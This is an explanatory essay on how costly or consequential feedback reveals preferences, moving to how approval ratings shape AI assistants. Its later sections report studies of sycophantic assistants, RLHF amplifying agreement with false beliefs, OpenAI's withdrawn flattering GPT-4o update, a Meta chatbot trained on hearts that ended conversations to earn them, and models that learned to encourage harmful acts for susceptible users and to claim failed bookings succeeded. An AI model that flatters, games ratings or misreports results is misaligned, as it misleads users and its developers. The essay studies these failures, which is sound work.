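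## Does feedback that costs more reveal more?

A respondent who is paid for accurate answers can lose money by repeating her party's line. By the same reasoning, a platform might trust Nora's purchases more than her comments, and her comments more than her likes. Economic theory supports that ranking only under certain conditions.

### When a cost makes a message believable

The standard account of costly signals is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. An employer can't tell which applicants are able, and pays 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to anyone without. Students learn nothing useful from the degree. For a less able student, the effort of a degree of length y is as bad as losing y in pay, but for an able student it is only as bad as losing y/2. Since the degree raises pay by 1, less able students stay away if y is above 1, and able students enrol if y is below 2. At any length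 between 1 and 2, only able students enrol, so the employer can trust the degree as a sign of ability. If the degree took the same effort from both groups, either everyone would enrol or nobody would, and the employer would learn nothing from it about who is able, however hard it was.

Buying a book is evidence that someone wants to read it, even though the price is the same for everyone, because people who want to read it gain more from owning it. More generally, for an action to be evidence of a value, people who hold that value must gain more from the action, after subtracting what they give up to do it, than people who don't.

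Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much people can learn from messages that cost nothing to send. Suppose a council asks Nora to rate how badly her street needs repairs, from 0 to 1, and wants its spending to match the true need. Every level of need is equally likely, and only Nora knows the true one. She wants the council to spend 0.1 more than the street needs. If the council believed her number, she would add 0.1. If it subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add more, so precise numbers would soon become useless.

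In the model, she can credibly say only whether the need is below or above 0.3. The council then spends 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the need is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so she has no reason to lie whether the need is below or above 0.3. If she wanted 0.25 more than the street needs, nothing she said would be credible. If she and the council wanted the same thing, she could give the exact number.

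Nora and a video app both gain if she sees videos she enjoys, so her survey answer can be quite informative even though it takes her almost no effort. A long comment may be much less informative. She might spend ten minutes on one because she is angry, has a free evening or feels loyal to the author. If people who don't value a post write long comments on it as often as people who do, a long comment is as uninformative as Nora's automatic likes for her friend's posts.

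*Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* (Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi, 2020) reports a Microsoft experiment that more directly compared the effort of giving feedback with the information it provided. Each of 518 online workers completed one of four questionnaires and then bookmarked articles and images that interested them. The researchers trained software to predict the bookmarks from the answers. They scored the predictions with F1, which rewards finding the bookmarked items without including others and equals 1 when the predictions are perfect.

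| Questionnaire | Median time | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing favourite categories | 16 seconds | 0.30 |
| Personality test | 29 seconds | 0.26 |
| Questions about activities, goals, inspirations and preferred qualities | 38 seconds | 0.34 |
| Rating twelve items | 55 seconds | 0.30 |

Rating items took more than three times as long as picking categories and predicted no better. The 38-second questionnaire did best, probably because Schnabel and colleagues had built it from reasons people gave for their choices in an earlier study. Its lead is somewhat uncertain, since each questionnaire had only about 120 to 135 respondents and the bookmarks had no consequences for them.

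### What people say they would pay

How much feedback reveals can depend more on whether it has consequences than on how much effort it takes. Economists often ask people how much they would pay for something, such as a cleaner lake, without collecting any money. *Hypothetical bias* is the gap between these answers and what people pay when the offer is real. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had measured both. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, so in a typical comparison, people said they would pay about $13.50 for something when real payments were $10. Some ratios were far higher, which pulled the mean up to 2.6. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Schmidt and Bijmolt estimated the average overstatement for consumer goods at 21%.

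Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstate what they would pay by more when the product is more valuable. Hypothetical answers could therefore rank an expensive camera above a cheap one that more people would buy. If everyone overstated by 35% for every product, the ranking wouldn't change, and a shop could correct the answers by dividing them by 1.35.

### Paying partisans to be right

Small payments also change what people report about political facts. Supporters of the president's party tend to describe the economy as healthier than its opponents do, even on questions with known answers. People may believe these answers, or they may give them to support their party.

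In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias. They ran experiments in two national surveys, which 618 Americans completed in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. The ten questions covered topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. A randomly chosen group was offered $1 per correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second. George W. Bush was president, so errors that understated economic problems flattered the Republican Party, and errors that overstated them flattered the Democrats. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers with errors that flattered the respondent's own party, minus the percentage with errors that were unflattering to it.

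| Answers from partisans | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Error that flatters their party | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Error that doesn't flatter their party | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues also paid people for correct answers, but they asked different questions and drew their samples from a large election survey in 2008 and from online workers in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues, these payments cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. The gap shrank further when Bullock's team also paid people for admitting that they didn't know.

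Researchers still dispute what the payments reveal. Partisans may know the truth and withhold it when it is embarrassing. In support of this, Prior and colleagues found that incentives reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics. Many partisans may instead not know the answer and guess in their party's favour, which would explain why payments for "don't know" helped. Others may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark correct. For example, a Democrat who distrusts official unemployment figures can still earn $2 by reporting one, which makes her paid answer less sincere than her unpaid one.

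Some people in the 2008 survey received no payment, only an on-screen request to answer as accurately as they could. Bias fell by 6.6 points, about as much as with money, but the share of correct answers rose only from 33.2% to 33.5%. Flattering errors fell by 3.4 points and unflattering ones rose by 3.2. The request seems to have made people less partisan without making them noticeably more accurate, perhaps because some overcorrected. The estimated fall in bias is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. In versions of the questions that mentioned Bush, the incentives had roughly half the effect, although that difference could be due to chance.

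Strange answers can also be sincere. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky ran several experiments designed to discourage people from endorsing rumours just to express hostility. He studied Republicans who said Barack Obama was a Muslim and Democrats who said federal officials knew of the September 11 attacks in advance. The treatments made almost no difference to how many people endorsed the rumours, and Berinsky concluded that most who did so believed them.

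Platforms can use only part of this method. A researcher can look up the unemployment rate, but nobody can look up how much Nora values gardening videos, so a platform can't pay her for reporting it correctly. It can ask her to answer carefully, or it can give her answer consequences, for instance by using it to choose her next twenty videos.

### A real price for the wrong question

Real money doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the summer of 2023.

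The researchers first found the smallest payment each student would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. A computer would then draw an offer for one randomly selected student at each university. If the offer was higher than her own figure, she would get the full offer in return for quitting. Under this rule, a student does best by stating her true minimum. Suppose Nora would quit for as little as $50. If she claims $80 and the computer draws $65, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she claims $30 and it draws $40, she must either quit for less than her account is worth to her or give up the payment.

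The students then considered a larger study, in which the researchers would ask all participating students at their university to deactivate their accounts. Each student said how much she would need to be paid to deactivate hers once the others had been asked. Finally, she chose between keeping things as they were and having every participant deactivate, herself included. She could demand money for the second option or give up money to get it.

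| What the average user required | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| To quit after the others have been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| For everyone taking part to quit | −$24 | −$6 |

A negative figure means the average user would pay. About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would pay to have everyone quit, although 92% and 86%, respectively, wanted to be paid to quit alone.

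The first figure is misleading because it takes everyone else's presence for granted. Set a student's well-being at zero in a world without TikTok, and measure changes in dollars. The average user in the study is at −24 when she and her fellow students all use it. She would need $55 to quit alone, so quitting alone must put her at −79:

−24 − (−79) = 55.

The $55 is the difference in value to her between two situations that are both worse for her than having no TikTok. Standard estimates would count it as a benefit of the platform, because they assume people who don't use a product are unaffected by it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people choose to use something they would rather didn't exist.

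This trap doesn't require a lapse of self-control, unlike the potato chips at the party. A student who thought about it for a month could still want $55 to leave by herself and be willing to pay $24 for everyone to leave. Both can be considered preferences, but they are about different outcomes.

If this explanation is right, people without accounts should suffer too. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), 83% of the TikTok non-users would pay something to have the platform shut down among participating students. Including non-users raises the average payment from $24 to $43. If that is a simple average over the 707 people in the TikTok sample, non-users would pay about $64 each, not far from the $79 loss implied for a user who quits alone. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing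 out as their main reason for staying. General hostility to technology is a weaker explanation, because students in an otherwise identical experiment wanted a substantial payment to have everyone give up map apps.

The figures for quitting together are less reliable than those for quitting alone. The larger study would go ahead only if the researchers recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university, and participants put the chance of the Instagram version happening at about 45%. Those who thought the TikTok or Instagram shutdown more likely placed an even lower value on the platform, so doubt alone probably didn't produce the negative result. Selection is a bigger concern, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Participants also had to hand over an account name and screenshots of their phone use, which may have led them to ask for more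 money to quit.

A question with no money at stake gives some idea of how much the results depended on who agreed to take part. Among Instagram users, 57% of those willing to take part said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 39% of those unwilling. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47% of users, so even after this adjustment, many people use a platform they say they would prefer didn't exist.

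For TikTok, though, the free and paid answers conflict. Only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60% would pay for everyone to quit for four weeks. The paid answer isn't necessarily more accurate, since someone might pay for a four-week break that her friends also took and still not want the app abolished.

### A dollar and an hour are not worth the same to everyone

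Prices also depend on how much people need money. Suppose losing an app for a month would cost Nora 10 units of well-being and her wealthier neighbour 4 units. An extra dollar is worth 0.2 units to Nora and 0.05 to the neighbour, so Nora would give up the app for $50 and the neighbour for $80. Comparing their prices would suggest that the neighbour cared more, although Nora would lose more than twice as much well-being.

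This affects the trap study's averages of −$24 and −$6, because students with plenty of money can move them further. It has little effect on the 60% and 46%, because whether a student would pay for a shared exit or demand payment doesn't depend on the value of a dollar to her. Comparing one person's prices for two things is also safer than comparing two people's prices for one thing. If Nora would pay $10 for a gardening course and $4 for a cooking course, the difference reflects what she expects from the courses, since a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases.

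Asking people to spend time instead of money creates similar problems, since a retired person can often spare an hour more easily than a parent with two jobs. Effort also filters out mild opinions. Suppose a post benefits 900 viewers by 1 each and harms 100 others by 5 each, for an average gain of 0.4. If people comment only when a post affects them by more than 3, the platform will receive 100 comments, all hostile. If the parent comments only when a post affects her by more than 8, she will say nothing even if she is one of the 100. Asking for longer comments would make this worse by raising everyone's threshold.

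### When to give a costly channel more weight

A platform with survey answers from a sample of users can start by comparing how often users who value a kind of post comment on it with how often other users do. A larger difference justifies giving comments more weight, regardless of how long they take to write. By this test, a one-tap "hide" button may well be more informative than a ten-minute comment, because few people have a reason to hide a post they want to see.

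The consequence of a choice also has to match the question researchers are asking. When Nora buys a gardening book for herself, she has good reason to choose one she expects to like, so the purchase is evidence about her taste. If she buys it for her mother, the purchase is evidence about her mother's taste, or about what the shop had left. Her subscription to an app that all her friends use may show only that she doesn't want to be the one person without it. To learn whether she would miss the app if it closed for everyone, researchers have to offer her a choice in which everyone loses it, as the campus study did.

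Feedback that requires a sacrifice should be used to compare how much people care only if the sacrifice is roughly equal for everyone. A platform could give every user five "show me more of this" tokens a week. Using one on gardening would leave one fewer for cooking, so users would have to give something up, but wealthier users couldn't buy extra tokens. The tokens would still favour people with time to use the app, and someone who mildly likes everything might never use one, so the platform would also need to keep an ordinary like button.

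## Do people rate highest the AI answers that serve them best?

A price can give people a reason to answer honestly, but not knowledge they lack. This is a particular problem for AI assistants, because people often rate an answer as soon as they read it. Suppose Nora snaps at a friend over a cancelled dinner and asks an assistant whether she was in the wrong. She can tell at once whether the reply is pleasant, but not whether following it will help the friendship.

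We can write her rating as

rating = c + k × w,

where c is how pleasant the answer is to read, w is how much better off it will leave her later, and k is the share of that later benefit she can foresee when she gives the rating. The answer's full value to her is c + w. Suppose a frank reply tells her to apologise, with c at −1 and w at 4, and a flattering reply says she did nothing wrong, with c at 1 and w at 0. The frank reply is worth 3 to her and the flattering one is worth 1. But if she can foresee only a quarter of the later benefit, she will give the frank reply 0 and the flattering reply 1. The frank reply gets the higher rating only if k is above one half.

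The numbers in this paragraph are invented. Four studies from 2026 measured both how much people approved of an AI assistant and something closer to how well it served them. In three, people gave lower ratings to the assistant that did better on the second measure. The fourth had mixed results.

### Ratings that come before the results

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft tested an assistant that made people think before it wrote anything, in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). They had 297 American workers each write two briefs with a chatbot, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, a randomly chosen half of the workers also had to use two panels. In the first panel, they stated who would read the brief and what it should achieve. The second panel broke the job into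 parts. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary chatbot.

| Panel group compared with the others | First brief (with panels) | Second brief (panels removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, AI grader (1–4 scale) | 0.09 higher | 0.07 higher |
| Quality, human raters | 0.44 higher | 0.43 higher |
| Average time | 27.8 minutes against 16.4 | 10.8 minutes against 10.6 |
| Mental load (1–10 scale) | 4.7 against 4.0 | 4.1 against 3.9 (not significant) |
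| Helpfulness of the AI (1–5 scale) | 0.34 lower | Not asked |

The panels led to better briefs, but people who used the panels rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control of it. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The AI grader, which read the briefs as plain text, found a small improvement. The human raters found a much larger one, but they read only 117 of the 594 briefs, and 107 of those counted towards this result. They also saw the original formatting, and the panel group's briefs had more headings, which may have impressed them.

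Someone in a hurry could reasonably have given the low helpfulness rating, since people spent more than eleven extra minutes on the first brief to improve it by less than a tenth of a point, according to the AI grader. But workers who had used the panels also wrote better second briefs, in almost no extra time. They gave the chatbot clearer instructions, scoring 14.4 out of 39 on a measure of how well they specified the job, compared with 11.1 for the others. The researchers asked about helpfulness only after the first brief, so the ratings could not reflect this later benefit.

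There was also some evidence of a longer-lasting benefit. Three days later, 65% of the panel group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. But only 159 people answered that survey, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Asking for ratings later would solve only part of the problem. Kewenig and colleagues point out that people may recognise such benefits only by comparing their work with other people's, which they may never do. A worker who writes a better second brief can't see the one she would have written without the panels. The paper also cites classroom research in which students learned more from active teaching but felt they had learned less.

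### Answers that users cannot check

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people describing in general terms what they want from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain then tested whether people's ratings of an assistant they had just used showed the same priority.

The researchers made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, by changing its instructions. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, another to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. The default version had no special instructions. To measure accuracy under pressure, the researchers asked each version factual questions and repeatedly challenged its answers. On a general-knowledge test without challenges, all four versions scored 53% or 54%. The instructions therefore affected how easily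 the model gave in to challenges, with little effect on its general knowledge.

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and rated that version on five-point scales. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them using the assistant's feedback. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5.

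| Version | Correct after challenges | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.78 higher | 0.64 higher | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 higher | 0.47 higher | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 higher | 0.52 higher | 0.24 |

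Users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and trusted it less than the default. Ratings of the other three versions did not differ significantly, although their accuracy ranged from about 9% to 60%. A developer relying only on these ratings would have marked down the most reliable version and missed that another almost always gave in.

This doesn't mean that users knowingly preferred wrong answers. The accuracy scores come from a separate test that they didn't take part in, and the policy questions they discussed had no agreed answers, so they had little chance to catch the assistant in an error. People who ask an assistant about something they don't understand are often in the same position. In the formula, k is low because they can't judge the answer, and it may stay low however long they wait.

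Participants' emails improved slightly with every version, and their final quality did not differ detectably between versions. The study shows a gap between approval and accuracy, but it doesn't show that the better-liked versions led to worse writing. Differences of up to about 0.2 points from the default are still plausible, which is large relative to the average improvement of 0.3. The email task may also have been too easy for franker feedback to make much difference.

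### Being told that you are right

Personal advice is a harder case because the user tells only one side of the story. Almost a third of American teenagers report using AI for "serious conversations" (Stanford University, 2026). Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford studied personal advice from AI in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

The researchers first compared the replies of 11 AI models with human judgements, some of them from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. When readers had blamed the person who posted, the models took that person's side 51% of the time, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up*, a public radio report. One person had left rubbish hanging in a tree because the park had no bins, and a model praised their intention to clean up.

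The researchers then ran three experiments with about 2,400 people in total (Fortune, 2026). In the first two, participants read about disputes in which they were supposedly in the wrong, and received either a flattering reply or one that challenged them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They exchanged eight rounds of messages, according to PsyPost. The chatbot affirmed half of the participants but not the others. Everyone then wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict.

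People who had talked to the affirming chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise, try to repair the relationship or change their behaviour. Yet they trusted their chatbot more, and Fortune reports that the number inclined to use it again was 13% higher. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants preferred the flattering models even when those models gave bad advice.

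Whether the affirming chatbot served its users worse depends partly on who was at fault. Participants in the third experiment chose conflicts in which they might have been wrong, but the chatbot had only their account. Someone who had been blaming herself unfairly could be better off feeling more confident and not apologising. The researchers also measured willingness to apologise, which is weaker evidence than an actual apology.

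A test by Naveed and Fain avoids some of this difficulty. They gave their four versions 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. The strongly sycophantic version told both sides that they were not at fault in 63% of the conflicts. The default did so in 25%, and even the accuracy-first version did so in 19%. Sometimes neither side is to blame, but a model that tells whoever is asking that they are not at fault gives Nora almost no evidence about her own behaviour, because her friend might get the same reassurance if he asked it about the dinner.

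More agreement does not always raise users' ratings. Users rated the strongly sycophantic version no better than the default, perhaps because the default already agreed with them so often. On one set of questions about users' opinions, the default agreed with the user 72% of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so about half the time. Naveed and Fain also cite research in which the effect of agreement on trust depended on the task and on how the assistant expressed agreement.

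Cheng and colleagues nevertheless warn that companies have a reason to keep sycophancy despite its harm, because it brings people back. Companies sometimes act against it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

### When feeling better is the purpose

In some tasks, a pleasant experience is a large part of the benefit. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, studied gratitude writing, an exercise that psychologists use to improve people's well-being. They asked 401 people to spend at least fifteen minutes writing either a letter of thanks or a reflection on what they were grateful for. An AI assistant called Ami suggested the next words to half of them and asked the other half questions, such as how a friendship had enriched a hobby. People could mark each question helpful or unhelpful with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

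Of the 199 people who had the questions, 110 rated at least one. Those who liked a larger share of the questions also reported a better experience with the system (correlation of 0.33). But that share did not correlate significantly with changes in their life satisfaction, gratitude, sense of moral uplift or balance of positive over negative feelings (correlations from −0.09 to 0.15).

This is weak evidence that the thumbs were uninformative about well-being. With so few people, their true correlation with the balance of feelings could plausibly be 0.3, almost as strong as their link with user experience. People also liked about 87% of the questions they rated, and so little variation makes any correlation harder to detect. The study measured well-being immediately after the writing, so it can't show whether the thumbs predicted anything longer-lasting.

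Of the two kinds of help, however, the one people rated higher also did more for their mood. People who received suggested wording rated the system higher and had larger gains in positive feelings than people who received questions, so a developer who chose between the two by rating would have picked the more beneficial one on that measure. Technical problems may explain part of the difference, since 16% of the people with questions said that the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% of those with suggested wording. But people with suggested wording also gave the AI more of the credit for the text, which could matter to someone who wants a letter to her mother to be her own.

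People can value comfort and respect for their own sake. If Nora has had a miserable day and wants sympathy, an assistant that offers it serves her, and her thumbs-up is accurate. Only the user can say whether she felt respected. The accuracy-first version in Naveed and Fain's study had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and point out flawed assumptions even when nobody asked. A person chatting about the four-day week could reasonably dislike that, even after thinking it over.

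When users rate how respected they felt, they report a feeling, but a rating of trust is partly a prediction about the assistant, and it can be wrong because people can trust an unreliable assistant. A single thumbs-up combines the two, so the developer can't tell whether a user liked the assistant's manners or believed what it said.

### Telling a valued kindness from a misleading one

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed both how warmly the assistant spoke and how much it agreed with users, so they can't tell which change the ratings reflected. A better experiment would vary warmth and agreement separately, by testing warm and cool versions of both an assistant that agrees with users and one that corrects their mistakes. If people rated warm corrections about as highly as warm agreement, developers could satisfy them without giving up accuracy. If people preferred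 cool agreement to warm corrections, they would mainly be rewarding the assistant for telling them they were right.

The Decoder reports that neither a neutral tone nor telling people the reply came from an AI changed the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that affirmation influenced people's judgement even without warmth. An assistant might be able to comfort Nora about the argument without making her less willing to apologise, as long as it didn't tell her she was right.

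Researchers could also let Nora read a reassuring reply and then show her that the assistant had told her friend the same thing. If she still valued the reply, as she might value a hug, her comfort did not depend on a false belief. If she felt cheated, her first rating was a poor guide to what she wanted. This test would reveal more than telling her that the reply came from an AI, because she could know that and still take its verdict seriously.

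Researchers could also ask Nora, before she describes the argument, whether she wants sympathy, an honest opinion or both. If she asks for honesty and then gives an honest reply a low rating, that may be because it hurt. She may also have found the reply tactless or wrong, so researchers would need to check its quality before dismissing her rating. If she asks for sympathy, she hasn't necessarily agreed to be told something false.

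Following people for longer would help most with advice whose results take time to appear. But if Nora rates the same reply again a month later, the reply may have changed how she judges the outcome. If it convinced her that she was right, she could lose the friend, blame him and still rate the advice highly. Researchers therefore need some evidence that doesn't depend on her opinion of the advice. For writing, the second briefs in the Microsoft study are such evidence, because graders could score them without asking the writers what they thought of the panels. For personal advice, researchers could randomly assign people to frank or flattering assistants, then ask both people in each dispute months later whether they had made up and whether they were glad of the result.

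## What happens when an AI system is trained on easy approval?

When Nora rates a flattering reply above a frank one, that single rating does little harm. The harm grows when a developer uses millions of such ratings to train an assistant to earn high ones. Training makes the kinds of replies that rate highly more common, so a slight preference for flattery in the ratings can become a strong tendency to flatter in the assistant.

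The general problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A measure tends to stop working well once people make it a target.

Suppose every answer has an accuracy A and an agreeableness G, each between −1 and 1. A misleading answer has a negative A, and a rude one has a negative G. To represent a trade-off between the two, assume that A² + G² = 1 for every answer. Users approve of an answer according to

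approval = A + 2G.

These users care about accuracy, but twice as much about agreeableness. Across answers drawn at random from the whole range, approval correlates with accuracy at 0.45, so a developer who checked would reasonably conclude that approval is a noisy but useful sign of accuracy.

Suppose the developer's assistant typically gives answers with A = 0.8 and G = 0.6, which get an approval of 2.00. The highest possible approval is √5, or about 2.24, and only an answer with A = 0.45 and G = 0.89 gets it. Training for approval therefore raises approval by 12% and cuts accuracy from 0.80 to 0.45.

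The correlation was misleading because it included terrible answers. Users disapprove of answers that are both rude and misleading, which makes approval look like a sign of accuracy. Among answers with positive A and positive G, the kind a decent assistant gives, the correlation is −0.73. The same training would help a bad assistant, since any assistant that starts with an accuracy below 0.45 ends up more accurate. A good assistant loses accuracy slowly at first, dropping by 0.09 over the first half of the rise in approval and by 0.26 over the second half.

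The fixed trade-off is a strong assumption, because a developer might find a way to correct people more tactfully and so raise both qualities. But if flattery is easier to produce than tact, training for approval will probably lead to flattery first.

### Why harder training can reverse a good result

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes an assistant agree more often with users' false beliefs. In the idealized version of the usual method, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the developer trains, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

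The effect of gentle training depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. With hard training, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose an assistant at first agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. The most charming tenth of agreeing answers earn 4 and the rest earn 0, so agreeing answers average only 0.4.

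| Training pressure (β) | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 95% |

These rewards are invented, but they show how a developer could test a signal with light training, see sycophancy fall, and then produce a sycophantic assistant by training harder on the same signal.

Shapira and colleagues add that training has little to amplify in an assistant that almost never agrees with false beliefs. If the assistant in the example had started out agreeing 1% of the time, a β of 1 would have raised that to only about 2%. But a β of 2 would have raised it to 29%, so a good starting point offers limited protection. In the paper's experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration.

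### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

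Tests of the model's answers before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

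The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, and a model that had learned to get thumbs-up responses would do well in them.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight, steer the model away from sycophancy through its training and standing instructions, and let users choose between several personalities. In its second account, OpenAI said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. The company also began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testers more influence, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

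Neither account describes an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes. OpenAI's view that user feedback probably made the problem worse is therefore an informed judgement, because the update changed several things at once.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test, in which Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to "Love" hearts. Users can add a heart by holding a finger on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The odds of being active that week were 8% higher when the share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher, compared with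 5% for thumbs-up.

The researchers trained a small language model on a million replies to predict which ones would receive a heart. They included extra replies with hearts to bring these to a tenth of the data. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tested those versions on users. Meta had not trained any of the ten directly for hearts.

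It then trained three new versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score based on annotators' judgements and 0.3 on a safety score. Each version went to a random group of users, and each group sent at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
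| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one person may send many.

Han and colleagues describe the larger fall in helpfulness as 16%, but a percentage means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The size of the fall is easier to judge from the formula that turns reward scores into raters' choices. A gap of 0.25 points implies that raters would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the answer from the version with a weight of 0.1 about 52% of the time.

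Both heart-trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily, and in one case kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. The heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for tone.

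Training produced more hearts, as expected from the predictor. A heart at the end of a good conversation was evidence that it had gone well, but saying goodbye sooner doesn't make a conversation better. The researchers chose hearts partly with long-term use in mind, and they suspect that using early goodbyes to get hearts could reduce it. They report no retention figures for the new versions.

### Singling out susceptible users

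An average over a million prompts can also hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Only some of the simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged them.

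Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could use details about each user to distinguish the two groups, even if gullibility was not among those details.

Even a group this small can affect what the model learns. Suppose susceptible users rate a harmful reply one point higher than a proper one, and everyone else rates it one point lower. Giving everyone the harmful reply lowers average approval by 0.96 points, but giving it only to the susceptible 2% raises the average by 0.02. Training therefore favours targeting whenever the model can tell the groups apart, and a developer who watches the average sees a slight improvement.

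In another setting, a booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not detect the changes. The therapy chatbot trained in the setting where 2% of users were susceptible scored no worse on these tests than it had before training.

All of this feedback was artificial, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real people reward harmful answers. The experiments show that a model can learn to identify such people if they exist, but not how many there are.

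A later study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), trained two small models to win over simulated audiences instead of individual users. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and were trained on the versions that most of twenty simulated people preferred. Although the models had been told to stay truthful, they produced more misleading, populist or harmful content after training in 18 of 20 comparisons.

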